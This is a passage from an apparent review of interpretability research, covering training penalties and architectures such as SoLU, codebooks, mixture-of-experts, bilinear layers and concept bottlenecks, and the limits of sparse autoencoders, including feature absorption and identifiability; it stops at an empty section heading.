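Whittington and colleagues proved that representing each factor with separate neurons minimizes the penalty when the factors are independent and the code is linear. Any independent factors will sometimes reach their extremes together, as in the first data set. In experiments with six independent factors, small linear networks separated them only when all the constraints were applied. Sparsity penalties did not have the same effect, so the researchers attribute the benefit of a ReLU to non-negativity. Deep networks trained on nonlinear data separated the factors only in their later layers.

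The factors are uncorrelated in both data sets above, so correlation can't explain the difference between them. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact conditions under which separate neurons incur a lower penalty than mixed ones in a linear autoencoder. The most important condition is which extreme combinations of the factors occur. Separate neurons are best if all of them occur, even when the factors are strongly correlated, but mixed neurons are best if enough are missing. In one example, removing a single data point changed the result.

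The same pattern appeared in nonlinear networks, including recurrent ones and an autoencoder for realistic images. Removing extreme combinations from the data caused much more mixing than adding correlations that left those combinations in place. But the theory requires perfect reconstruction, and when Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, very rare combinations stopped mattering. That could be important for language, where many conceivable combinations of topics almost never occur.

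### A flaw in the energy argument

Whittington and colleagues have since corrected one of their theorems, which holds only if the activations are a linear function of the factors. Their counterexample has four neurons and two independent factors, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. It gives each of the two mixed coordinates from the 45-degree rotation one neuron for its positive values and another for its negative values. Each neuron is then zero for half the inputs and needs no offset. The average energy is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with the same total weight cost.

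Splitting the original factors in this way also gives an energy of 2/3, so the energy penalty does not favor separate neurons over mixed ones in this example. A ReLU network can easily make such a split. The evidence that energy penalties separate factors in nonlinear networks is therefore experimental. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) found in *Convex Efficient Coding* that splitting is optimal for dense codes like those in the retina but not for sparse ones like those in the cortex.

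In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) found conditions under which a network trained to classify its inputs must separate the factors, even if it can learn nonlinear codes. The factors must never be negative, and the layer must have exactly as many neurons as factors. Under these conditions, the solution with the least activity among those that classify best has one neuron for each factor. In simulations, networks with a ReLU gradually reached this arrangement, and weight decay sped it up. Networks without the ReLU recovered the same information but kept it mixed.

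These conditions are hard to meet in a language model, where nobody knows the number of factors. Zhou and Klindt also proved that with too few neurons, the best code is generally nonlinear and the factors can't be recovered this way. Allowing negative factors made the separation much worse in their simulations. Their evidence from real networks is indirect. In vision models, neurons that score as more interpretable are more likely to have a close counterpart in another model, and this pattern is weaker in three small language models. Shared factors would explain this, but similar training data could also produce similar neurons for other reasons.

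Non-negativity may matter most for whether structure aligns with individual neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) studied recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks and focused on two that require unrelated computations. Networks with softplus, an activation function that is always positive, mostly used separate neurons for the two tasks. With tanh, which can be negative, only 30% of the neurons specialised, but the tasks still used separate subspaces.

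### L1 penalties on a network's own activations

The L1 penalty, familiar from SAEs, can also be applied to the network itself. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained language models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters on

prediction loss + λ × (average of |h|),

where h is a neuron's activation and the average covers all tokens, neurons and MLP layers. Their models used a ReLU in the gate instead of the usual SiLU, so that neurons could be exactly zero.

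In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each MLP layer had 5,632 neurons. An average token activated 911 of them without the penalty and fewer than 30 with a mild penalty, while average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 46.4% to 46.2%. Larger models needed even fewer active neurons. Predictable fragments of web addresses activated few neurons, while informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many.

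This is strong evidence that activations can be made sparse at a realistic scale with little loss of performance, though some neurons stopped firing altogether. But Cetin and colleagues were trying to make models faster, and their results don't show whether the neurons became easier to interpret. Anthropic's earlier experiments, in which sparsely active neurons stayed polysemantic, give reason to doubt that they did.

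An L1 penalty can even preserve polysemanticity. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues studied a toy autoencoder with at least as many neurons as features. The penalty makes each feature concentrate on a single neuron, usually the one that responded to it most strongly at the start of training. Two features sometimes start out strongest on the same neuron. If one raises the neuron's activation and the other lowers it, a ReLU on the output removes the interference between them, so nothing in the loss moves them to separate neurons.

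With n features and m neurons, there are about n²/2 pairs of features. The chance that a pair shares its strongest neuron is 1/m, and half of those pairs have opposite signs. That gives about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons, or 16 for 256 features and 1,024 neurons, which closely matched the experiments. Cammarata's method of counting poles would not count any of these neurons as polysemantic, because the two features on each neuron have opposite signs.

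The toy data never contain two features at once. If the features occurred together, sharing a neuron would cause errors, and training might separate them. Still, this is another way neurons can become polysemantic without superposition, and adding neurons reduces this polysemanticity only gradually.

### Short connections and separate clusters

Other penalties act on how neurons connect. Brain-inspired modular training, introduced in *Seeing is Believing* (2023), gives every neuron a position in space and adds

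λ × Σ (length of connection × |weight|)

to the loss. A weight of 0.5 costs 2 if the neurons are 4 units apart, but only 0.5 if they are 1 unit apart. During training, the method also swaps neurons' positions when this shortens their connections, which doesn't affect what the network computes. The resulting networks are small, and some have modules that are visible in a diagram. But the penalty is a weighted form of L1, so part of the tidiness probably comes from having fewer connections. A visible cluster also needs a separate test to show that it has a job of its own.

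*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) uses a more recent penalty that doesn't depend on neurons' positions. It multiplies each neuron's activity by the squared size of its outgoing weights, so it is largest for very active neurons with strong outgoing connections. On tasks made of separable parts, ordinary training found solutions that mixed the parts, while training with this penalty found modular ones, but only when there was enough training data.

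Researchers can also reward separation between clusters directly. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) did this in small networks with little loss of accuracy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, extended the approach to transformers. They divide the neurons into clusters in advance and measure

C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights).

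If a layer has two weights of 3 within clusters and two weights of 1 between them, C is (3² + 3²)/(3² + 3² + 1² + 1²) = 18/20, or 0.9. Training minimises the prediction loss minus λC. In an ordinary image classifier, the best division found into two clusters had a C of 0.6, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Golechha and colleagues tested the clusters by switching them off. In a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, some of the four clusters specialised. One cluster could recognise deer with the other three off, and accuracy on deer fell sharply when only that cluster was off. The full network was more than 95% accurate in every category. A one-layer transformer also learned modular addition perfectly with almost no weight between clusters.

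The evidence from language is weaker. When GPT-2 Small was fine-tuned on Wikipedia text with this penalty, most of its correct predictions needed only one or two of the four clusters. With ordinary fine-tuning, many needed three or four. However, the clusters were about equally useful overall, and the number needed for a prediction doesn't show what each one did. The result could be similar if each cluster had learned its own version of the same skill, which would be fracture rather than useful modularity.

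A module can be specialised without being able to work alone. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux (2026) made groups of neurons compete during training. When only some groups could be active at once, each became usable without the others. When all were active, the groups still specialised but came to depend on each other, so someone studying one of them in isolation would misunderstand it.

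### Topographic language models

In the brain, neighbouring neurons tend to respond to similar things. Topographic penalties try to reproduce this by placing a network's units on a sheet. *TopoLM* (2024) applies one to every attention and MLP layer of a 12-block transformer. For each layer, the penalty is

½ × (1 − r),

where r is the correlation, over pairs of units, between how similarly two units respond and how close together they are. It is zero if similarity follows closeness perfectly. The model could satisfy the penalty cheaply by copying one pattern through all its layers, so TopoLM also needs a safeguard against that.

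The topographic model had a validation loss of 3.075, compared with 2.966 for the same model without the penalty, so it gave the correct next token about 10% less probability on average. *TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty, 2025) reported no significant loss of performance with a different topographic penalty, applied to image models and two small language models, GPT-Neo-125M and NanoGPT. *Topoformer* (2025) produced a similar layout in a BERT-style model by restricting connections to nearby units, also without a significant loss of performance.

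*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) arranges units from the vision, audio and language parts of a multimodal model on one sheet. It obtains these units by passing each layer's activations through a trained map, so some of the spatial order may come from the map instead of the original neurons.

A tidy layout makes it easier to find units that respond alike. But much of the evidence for these models is that they resemble the brain, and resembling the brain is a different goal from being interpretable. A region that responds mostly to verbs might not be what the network uses to process verbs, and checking that would take the same kind of ablation as the deer cluster. The penalty also rewards neighbouring units for responding alike, so it can encourage redundant copies.

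## Architectures that force structure

A penalty increases the loss when representations are disordered, but a network can still end up disordered if that lowers the rest of the loss by more. An architectural constraint makes some kinds of disorder impossible on any input, though disorder can still develop during training in whatever the designer left unconstrained. Architecture can also affect legibility by accident. Cammarata found that general improvements to InceptionV1 made its last layer readable, and other researchers have tried to design architectures that make networks legible.

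### An activation function that favours single neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in a transformer's MLP layers with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. SoLU multiplies each neuron's value by its share, which makes a feature much weaker if it is spread over several neurons. Suppose a layer has four neurons and represents a feature with a vector of magnitude 4. If the feature uses one neuron, as (4, 0, 0, 0), that neuron's share is about 0.95 and the result is about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If the feature is spread evenly, as (2, 2, 2, 2), each share is 0.25 and the result is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has a magnitude of only 1.

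SoLU alone made neurons look much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding layer normalisation after SoLU, which subtracts the vector's mean and rescales the result to a standard size. Models with up to 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary ones within about 5% of their size.

To measure readability, the researchers spent a minute or two on each neuron, judging whether a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations on text. They did not know which model the neuron came from. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60%. The readable neurons included three that responded to the word "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. In the 50-billion-parameter model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons from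 each version, that difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance.

The normalisation step, it turned out, can also undo SoLU's shrinking. It gives the same output for a vector and a smaller copy of it, so (2, 0, 2, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.2, 0) both become (1, −1, 1, −1). A feature that SoLU has shrunk can therefore return at full size whenever nothing stronger is active. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", and found that weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after normalisation than before.

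The readability ratings were based on activations from before normalisation, so they would not have shown this. Elhage and colleagues suspect that many features the model needs are hidden in small activations, where they are harder to study than in an ordinary model. They also lost confidence in the ratings because a neuron can be consistent at its strongest activations and mixed at weaker ones. With any constraint, if mixing features lowers the loss, training may move the mixing to wherever the constraint is weakest, and a test of the constrained part alone won't detect it.

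### Replacing activations with codes

A stricter constraint eliminates the small activations that could otherwise encode features. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) gives each constrained layer a codebook, a learned list of vectors called codes. The layer finds the k codes closest in direction to its activation and passes on only their sum.

Suppose the activation is (2, 1.2), k is 2 and there are four codes.

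| Code | Cosine similarity to the activation |
|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 0.86 |
| B = (1, 1) | 0.97 |
| C = (0, 2) | 0.51 |
| D = (−1, 1) | −0.24 |

The layer selects A and B, so its output is (2, 1). It would give the same output for the input (4, 2.4), because cosine similarity ignores length. A code is either on or off, whereas an SAE latent also has a strength. With four codes and k = 2, the layer has only six possible outputs.

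The codebook also differs from an SAE because it is part of the network. Tamkin and colleagues inserted codebooks into trained transformers and fine-tuned the whole model. Performance was significantly worse when they trained only the codebooks. That version resembles a VQ-VAE, an autoencoder that replaces its hidden vectors with entries from a learned list.

They first tested a small transformer that predicted the moves of a made-up machine with 100 states. Each MLP layer had only 128 neurons, but they found codes for specific digits in specific states, out of 686 possible combinations. Codes identified the machine's state with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best-matching neurons. Swapping in the codes for another state made the model predict as if the machine were in that state.

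This is good evidence that the codes do what their labels suggest, but the model used only one code at a time, and just 64% of the moves it generated were valid, compared with 97% for the original model. Using 128 codes at a time raised this to 96%, but a combination of 128 codes is much harder to interpret.

The largest model tested had 410 million parameters. With eight codes active in each attention head, its loss rose from 2.41 to 2.74, about the same as that of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. With 64 codes, the loss was 2.55. Codes could still control the topic of generated text. Filling the relevant codebooks with football codes raised the share of texts about football from 7.5% to 95%.

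### When experts specialise

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router multiplies each token's vector by a matrix to score every expert, or small MLP, and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Developers use this design because it is efficient, so any gain in readability doesn't reduce efficiency. If each expert performed a single function, the layer would already be divided into modules that people could study separately.

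*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that toy mixture-of-experts networks were less polysemantic than dense ones with comparable loss. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested 12 language models by training classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and LaTeX code, from only a few neurons. Classifiers limited to one neuron did considerably better on experts than on ordinary MLP layers, and the advantage was greatest in models that use a small fraction of their experts for each token.

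A model that used about 1 billion parameters per token beat a dense model from the same family that used 7 billion, so the number of active parameters doesn't explain the result. But Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent it. Some of the advantage may come from this sorting, since inneratom-ai found that a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective.

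They also had a language model describe whole experts, based on the text where each expert added the largest vector to the residual stream. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and another continues text about Iranian administrative districts. Most descriptions were accurate enough to distinguish an expert's strongest examples from those of other experts. The same language model then wrote new sentences that should activate 30 of the experts in the model OLMoE, and the researchers checked them by hand. The expected expert was usually among the top eight in its layer for its contribution to the predicted word. But OLMoE uses only eight experts per token in each layer, so this shows little more than that the router chose the expert.

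In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found much less specialisation. For each expert, they identified the 20 SAE latents that best predicted whether the router would choose it, and sorted the descriptions of all the latents into about 50 topics. If an expert covered a single domain, its 20 latents should fall into one topic, while random assignment would spread them over about 17. The average was 11.3 topics in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, so each expert has some thematic focus but still covers many unrelated topics.

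Both results could be right, because Herbst and colleagues described what an expert does when its output is largest, while Lasy and colleagues described everything that causes tokens to be routed to it. An expert, like a neuron, can look specialised in its largest outputs but mixed over its full range.

This mixing happens partly because training usually includes a load-balancing loss, which penalises using some experts much more than others. A small batch of text may cover only a few subjects, but the loss still spreads the batch's tokens over all the experts. Tokens about medicine then go to many experts, and each expert receives tokens on many subjects. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) proves in a simplified setting that load balancing makes the router ignore whatever the tokens have in common, which could include their subject.

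Wang and colleagues also point out that tokens with similar vectors must get similar router scores, because the scores come from a linear map. Experts can therefore specialise only in distinctions already present in the residual stream, and explaining the experts is at least as hard as explaining the token vectors. When different models answered the same mathematics question, about 60% of their expert use overlapped, no more than for entirely different questions. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) found that common words such as "the" and "in" go to the same small group of experts in every domain, while technical terms are spread over many others.

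Developers can change the routing rule to encourage specialisation. In *EMO* (2026), the router chooses a pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document must use experts from that pool. Most documents stay on one subject, so this should lead groups of experts to specialise by subject without subject labels. The aim is for each group to be usable on its own.

The largest models in these studies have tens of billions of parameters. Herbst and colleagues expect their results to hold for larger models such as DeepSeek-V3, but they didn't have the hardware to test this.

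### Reading a layer from its weights

Bilinear layers make it easier to see how a layer computes its output, which even a well-labelled expert or code doesn't show. A bilinear layer is a gated layer without the SiLU, so each neuron's activation is g × u, the product of two weighted sums of the inputs. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) showed that linear algebra can break such a layer's computation into simple parts without running the model on any data.

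If w and v are the neuron's two lists of input weights, its activation for an input x is

(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x.

The matrix wvᵀ contains one number for every pair of inputs. Its transpose, vwᵀ, gives the same result, so their average does too:

Q = ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ).

If an output adds up several neurons, its Q is the weighted sum of theirs. Q is symmetric, so it has a set of perpendicular directions e₁, e₂, … of length 1, called eigenvectors, each with a number λ, called an eigenvalue. The output is then

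λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + ….

Each term depends on how far the input points along a single direction, and the directions don't interact. A researcher can rank the directions by the size of their eigenvalues and ignore those with small eigenvalues.

For example, suppose x₁ is 1 if the text contains "not", and x₂ is 1 for "bad" and −1 for "good". A neuron with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) outputs x₁x₂. The rows of Q are (0, ½) and (½, 0), and its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The output is therefore

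¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

- "Bad" alone gives ¼ − ¼ = 0.
- "Not bad" gives 1 − 0 = 1.
- "Not good" gives 0 − 1 = −1.

Pearce and colleagues found a very similar circuit in a six-layer language model trained on children's stories. The circuit makes positive words more likely after phrases like "not bad", and has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). They chose this circuit because it was clear, but across three language models, two eigenvectors were enough to predict most output features with a correlation above 0.75, measured only on inputs where the feature was active.

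In a classifier of handwritten digits, the main eigenvectors looked like pen strokes or whole digits. Keeping only a handful of them for each digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The researchers also used the eigenvectors to design patterns that, when added to images, made the classifier misread the images. They designed these patterns without running the classifier, which is strong evidence that the eigenvectors describe what the layer computes.

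Bilinear layers reached the same loss as standard gated layers when trained for the same time, and a slightly higher loss when trained on the same amount of data. The largest language model in the main experiments had 16 layers.

The main limitation is that the researcher has to choose an output direction before calculating the eigenvectors. A digit classifier has an obvious direction for each digit, but in the language models Pearce and colleagues took the directions from SAEs, so any problems with those dictionaries also affected the method. The formula also covers only one layer. Feeding one bilinear layer into another gives products of four inputs, and each further layer doubles that number, so a deep network can be hard to read even if each layer is simple.

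### Building in a symmetry

Sometimes the designer knows how the data can change without changing in any important way. For example, a cat is still a cat if it moves to another part of the picture. An *equivariant* layer f guarantees that a known change to the input has a known effect on the activations:

f(Tx) = T′f(x),

where T changes the input and T′ is the matching change to the activations. Convolutional layers, the basis of InceptionV1 and many other image classifiers, do this for position. They use the same weights everywhere in the picture, so moving the cat moves the activations by a matching amount, apart from effects at the edges and from shrinking the image between layers.

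A layer can also share weights across rotations. Suppose it has four copies of an edge detector, each turned a quarter-turn further than the last, with activations (5, 1, 0, 2) on some picture. Turning the picture by a quarter-turn shifts every activation one place, giving (2, 5, 1, 0). A researcher who understands one copy understands all four, and the layer has a quarter as many weights to learn. Vision models often learn similar families of neurons without this constraint, and Elhage and colleagues say that recognising them can make circuits up to 50 times simpler to describe.

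Equivariance also works for continuous rotations if the layer uses pairs of activations that turn when the picture turns. When the picture turns by 30 degrees, a pair with frequency 1 turns by 30 degrees and a pair with frequency 2 by 60. Fel and colleagues had to search a trained network for a block that followed curves around a loop in this way, whereas an equivariant layer can guarantee the pattern for every feature it learns.

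However, equivariance doesn't prevent polysemanticity, because it determines how features change when the input is transformed, not what they represent. A neuron could respond to both curves and dog ears, as long as its rotated copies mix rotated curves and ears in the same way.

Building in the wrong symmetry also makes some tasks impossible. A network that must give the same answer however an image is rotated can't distinguish a 6 from a 9. Exact symmetries are harder to find in language. Elhage and colleagues noticed families of neurons for the same token in different languages. These families could be an abstract form of equivariance, but translation between languages is not an exact operation that a designer can build into a layer.

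### Forcing a network through named concepts

With all these constraints, the network learns its own features. In a *concept bottleneck*, the developer instead chooses a list of concepts that people understand, labels the training data with them and trains one layer to predict the labels. The network must then compute its output from those predictions.

The largest language model of this kind appears to be Steerling-8B, with about 8 billion parameters, which the company Guide Labs built. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the team created a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. The concept layer comes after the transformer and just before the step that scores each possible word. A word's score is

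sum of the concepts' contributions + residual,

where the residual is whatever the concepts don't explain. Suppose the word "goal" scores 3.0, and the concept "sports" contributes 1.8 of this. Removing the concept lowers the score to exactly 1.2, and no separate experiment is needed to know that. But this arithmetic only covers the last step. The transformer that works out which concepts are present is as hard to read as any other, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand all of it.

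The best evidence of how Steerling-8B's concept layer affects performance comes from training models with and without the layer across a thousandfold range of compute. The layer made performance slightly worse, but the gap did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. That is a good result, but it doesn't isolate the layer's effect, because the models differ in other ways too.

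### How much gets around the bottleneck

Steerling-8B's concept layer is only a partial bottleneck, because named concepts supply just part of each prediction. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* lists three routes through the layer: about 33,000 named concepts, about 100,000 more that the model discovers by itself, and a residual for everything else. The discovered concepts get names only after training, if someone works out what they mean. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* nonetheless describes the layer as a bottleneck that forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts.

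Madsen and colleagues report that larger models relied more on concepts and less on the residual for their predictions. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much *leakage* occurs, meaning how much information a concept carries beyond what its name describes. They give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The layer might give "sports" a value of 0.90 in text about men and 0.91 in text about women. A person would read both as "sports", but the next step could use the difference.

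*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, rounding every concept value to 0 or 1. Both values then become 1, and the difference disappears. Steerling-8B uses continuous values, according to *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), so it could have this kind of leakage.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests image classifiers for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels are unrelated to the pictures, and retraining the model. A model that relies only on what the concepts mean should then do no better than chance, which is 10% on a task with ten categories. LF-CBM, an existing design, leaked strongly because its last step uses continuous concept values. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage. Running the same test on small language models with Steerling's concept layer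 would measure leakage better than the share of each prediction that goes through concepts.

A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, raises the concern that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts don't cause its decisions. The additive design partly addresses this, because each concept's contribution is part of the score. But a concept's name can still be misleading even when the concept affects the output exactly as the arithmetic predicts.

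### What the designer has to know

The constraints differ in how much the designer needs to know about the data before training, which affects how much work is left afterwards.

| Known beforehand | Constraint | Left to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the content | SoLU, codebooks, standard mixture-of-experts layers, bilinear layers | What each neuron, code, expert or eigenvector means |
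| Which tokens belong to the same document | Mixture-of-experts layers with a shared pool for each document | What each group of experts does |
| A symmetry | Equivariant layers | Which features the layer has learned |
| A list of concepts, with labelled data | Concept bottlenecks | What the labels leave out |

Constraints that need no knowledge of the content can be used on any data and can reveal features nobody expected, but someone still has to interpret the results. With a concept list, the features have names from the start, but the list can include only concepts someone has already thought of. A list for addition modulo 113 would probably have included digits and carrying but not the circles that the network used.

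## Does sparsity single out the right features?

Some of what a sparse autoencoder finds may come from the sparsity requirement instead of the network. A sparse objective can recover the features a network uses only if the network represents them as directions that add up, with only a few active at once. The true features must also give a lower loss than any other dictionary, the encoder must be able to compute the right code, and training must find it. Researchers who favour subspaces doubt the first condition, and even where it holds, the others can fail.

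### When a sparse code is unique

The easier half of the problem is finding the code when the dictionary is already known. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition for the code to be unique. If at most m entries are active, the code is unique as long as every set of 2m directions in the dictionary is linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. If two different codes gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2m directions that adds up to zero, which linear independence rules out.

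Suppose a dictionary contains A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.71, 0.71), and two latents can be active. The activation (2, 1) equals both 2A + B and A + 1.41C. Both codes are exact and have the same L0. The second has a lower L1 norm, but the network may still use the first.

Checking every combination is impossible for a real dictionary, since there are about 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 latents out of 4,096. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore consider only the combinations that occur in the data. They prove that two training runs give nearly the same dictionary and codes under these conditions:

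- Both SAEs reconstruct the activations accurately.
- The directions used by any two inputs, taken together, are close to perpendicular.
- Latents occur in varied combinations, so no two of them always fire together.
- The strengths of the active latents vary enough.

The second condition fails in the example because C is only 45 degrees from A and B. Nelson and colleagues also prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable activations, since two SAEs can share a dictionary, reconstruct equally well and still activate different latents on the same input.

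Nobody knows how many features a language model has. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers this case, and its conditions identify the smallest set of features that accounts for the data. Even if only one set meets those conditions, it may not be the set the network uses. If two runs disagree, at least one has failed to find the network's features, but they may also agree because both made the same mistake.

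### Absorption

One such mistake occurs when one feature is a special case of another. Suppose the direction (1, 0) represents "animal" and (0, 1) represents whatever else makes something a dog. Dogs then produce the activation (1, 1), and other animals produce (1, 0). Out of 100 tokens, 20 are about dogs, 30 about other animals and 50 about neither.

| Tokens | Latents active in a faithful dictionary | Latents active after absorption |
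|---|---|---|
| 30 about other animals | animal | animal |
| 20 about dogs | animal and dog | dog |
| 50 about neither | none | none |
| Total active latents | 70 | 50 |

In the second dictionary, the "dog" latent points along (1, 1), so it reconstructs a dog token by itself. The "animal" latent keeps its direction, but its encoder weights are (1, −1), which give 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. Both dictionaries reconstruct every token exactly, but the second uses 20 fewer active latents. Its L1 penalty is also lower, about 58 instead of 70, given that a dog latent with a unit-length direction activates at 1.41. A sparse objective therefore favours a latent that seems to represent "animal" but is inactive on every dog token.

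Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves a general version of this result for dictionaries with an L1 penalty. In the faithful version, "dog" turns on only while another latent is active, which never happens in an optimal dictionary. The proof assumes each input gets its best possible code, so a better encoder wouldn't prevent absorption. Features that vary independently easily satisfy Dorrell's conditions, as do most categories that exclude each other, such as mammals and fish.

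Dorrell also shows that widening a dictionary keeps splitting its categories until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent. Real SAEs met Dorrell's conditions on their training data, but increasingly failed them on less similar data. The dictionary therefore depends on the text used as well as on the network.

*On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives conditions under which the true features have the lowest loss and absorption is a local minimum where training gets stuck. Better optimisation could then prevent absorption. In the dog example, however, the absorbed dictionary has a lower loss than the true features, so even a perfect optimiser would arrive at it.

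### Too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that setting L0, the average number of active latents, below the true number of active features changes what the latents mean. A lower L0 also gives a simpler description with more error. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice, as long as it is reasonably small.

Suppose two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), tend to occur together. Out of 100 tokens, 20 have both, 10 have only the first, 10 have only the second and 60 have neither. If the SAE can activate only one latent at a time, the correct dictionary has a squared error of 1 on each token with both features, or 20 in total. If the latents are instead tilted towards each other, to (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), the error is 0.2 on each of the 40 tokens with at least one feature, or 8 in total, so the wrong dictionary reconstructs the data better.

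Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in trained SAEs. In their smallest test, five perpendicular features were each active 40% of the time, for a true L0 of 2. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned the features perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started another SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. Four latents gained a component of the feature correlated with their own. When the correlation was negative, the component was negative too. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly include a negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

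A larger test had 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. The correct dictionary would therefore look worse than an incorrect one on the usual plots of reconstruction against sparsity. Setting L0 too high also mixed features but left many latents correct, whereas setting it too low affected all of them.

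### One-step encoders

Even with a perfect dictionary, an SAE has to compute each code in a single step, and the triangle example showed that this isn't always possible. O'Neill and Klindt measured the effect on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. They trained encoders directly on the correct codes, so the dictionary didn't matter. Encoders with a hidden layer consistently beat the SAE's one-step encoder, and wider hidden layers did better.

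Nelson and colleagues first allowed negative latent values in a TopK SAE, then added a penalty that pushes directions used together closer to perpendicular, and then gave it a stronger encoder. The encoder makes five passes over each activation and uses the previous code to correct the next one. The table shows the overlap between training runs, which is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

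| SAE | Overlap, made-up data | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| With negative values | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| With the penalty too | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| With the five-pass encoder too | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

On the synthetic data, the five-pass encoder removed almost all the variation between runs. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, it reconstructed activations best but varied most between runs. Nelson and colleagues attribute this variation to the difficulty of training the encoder. Another possibility is that real activations have many good sparse codes, and a more powerful encoder can find more of them.

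### What the objective favours

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) derives an optimal solution for a simplified SAE whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder, with no offsets or sparsity penalty. If the features in superposition form opposite pairs or polygons, reading each feature along its own direction minimises the reconstruction error. This recovers the features exactly only when they are so rare that two are almost never active at once. Otherwise, some features shrink and others vanish.

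Suppose the triangle's features A, B and C have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Their readings are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so only A remains after the ReLU, at less than half its original strength.

The SAE causes only part of this problem. Equal amounts of A, B and C cancel out, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation as 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. No method or later layer could distinguish the two cases from that activation alone. A search could still find A and B at 0.4 and 0.2, but the SAE also loses B. The theory also leaves out the sparsity penalty, so it doesn't show how a penalty would change the solution.

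*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (ICML 2026) analyses sparse reconstruction with unlimited data and finds that the objective itself can favour merging two features into one latent or splitting one feature across several. Absorption and differences between seeds arise because the SAE learns latents in sequence, and each one changes what is left for the others to reconstruct. For example, if a "dog" latent comes first, it can account for the dog tokens completely and leave only other animals for the "animal" latent.

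The same paper distinguishes finding a feature's direction from finding when it is active. In the absorbed dictionary, the "animal" latent has the right direction but stays off for dogs, while the "dog" latent fires at the right times but has the wrong direction. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the other, except under special conditions such as one feature dominating at a time. These results don't establish how often real language models meet such conditions.

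### SAEs on random networks

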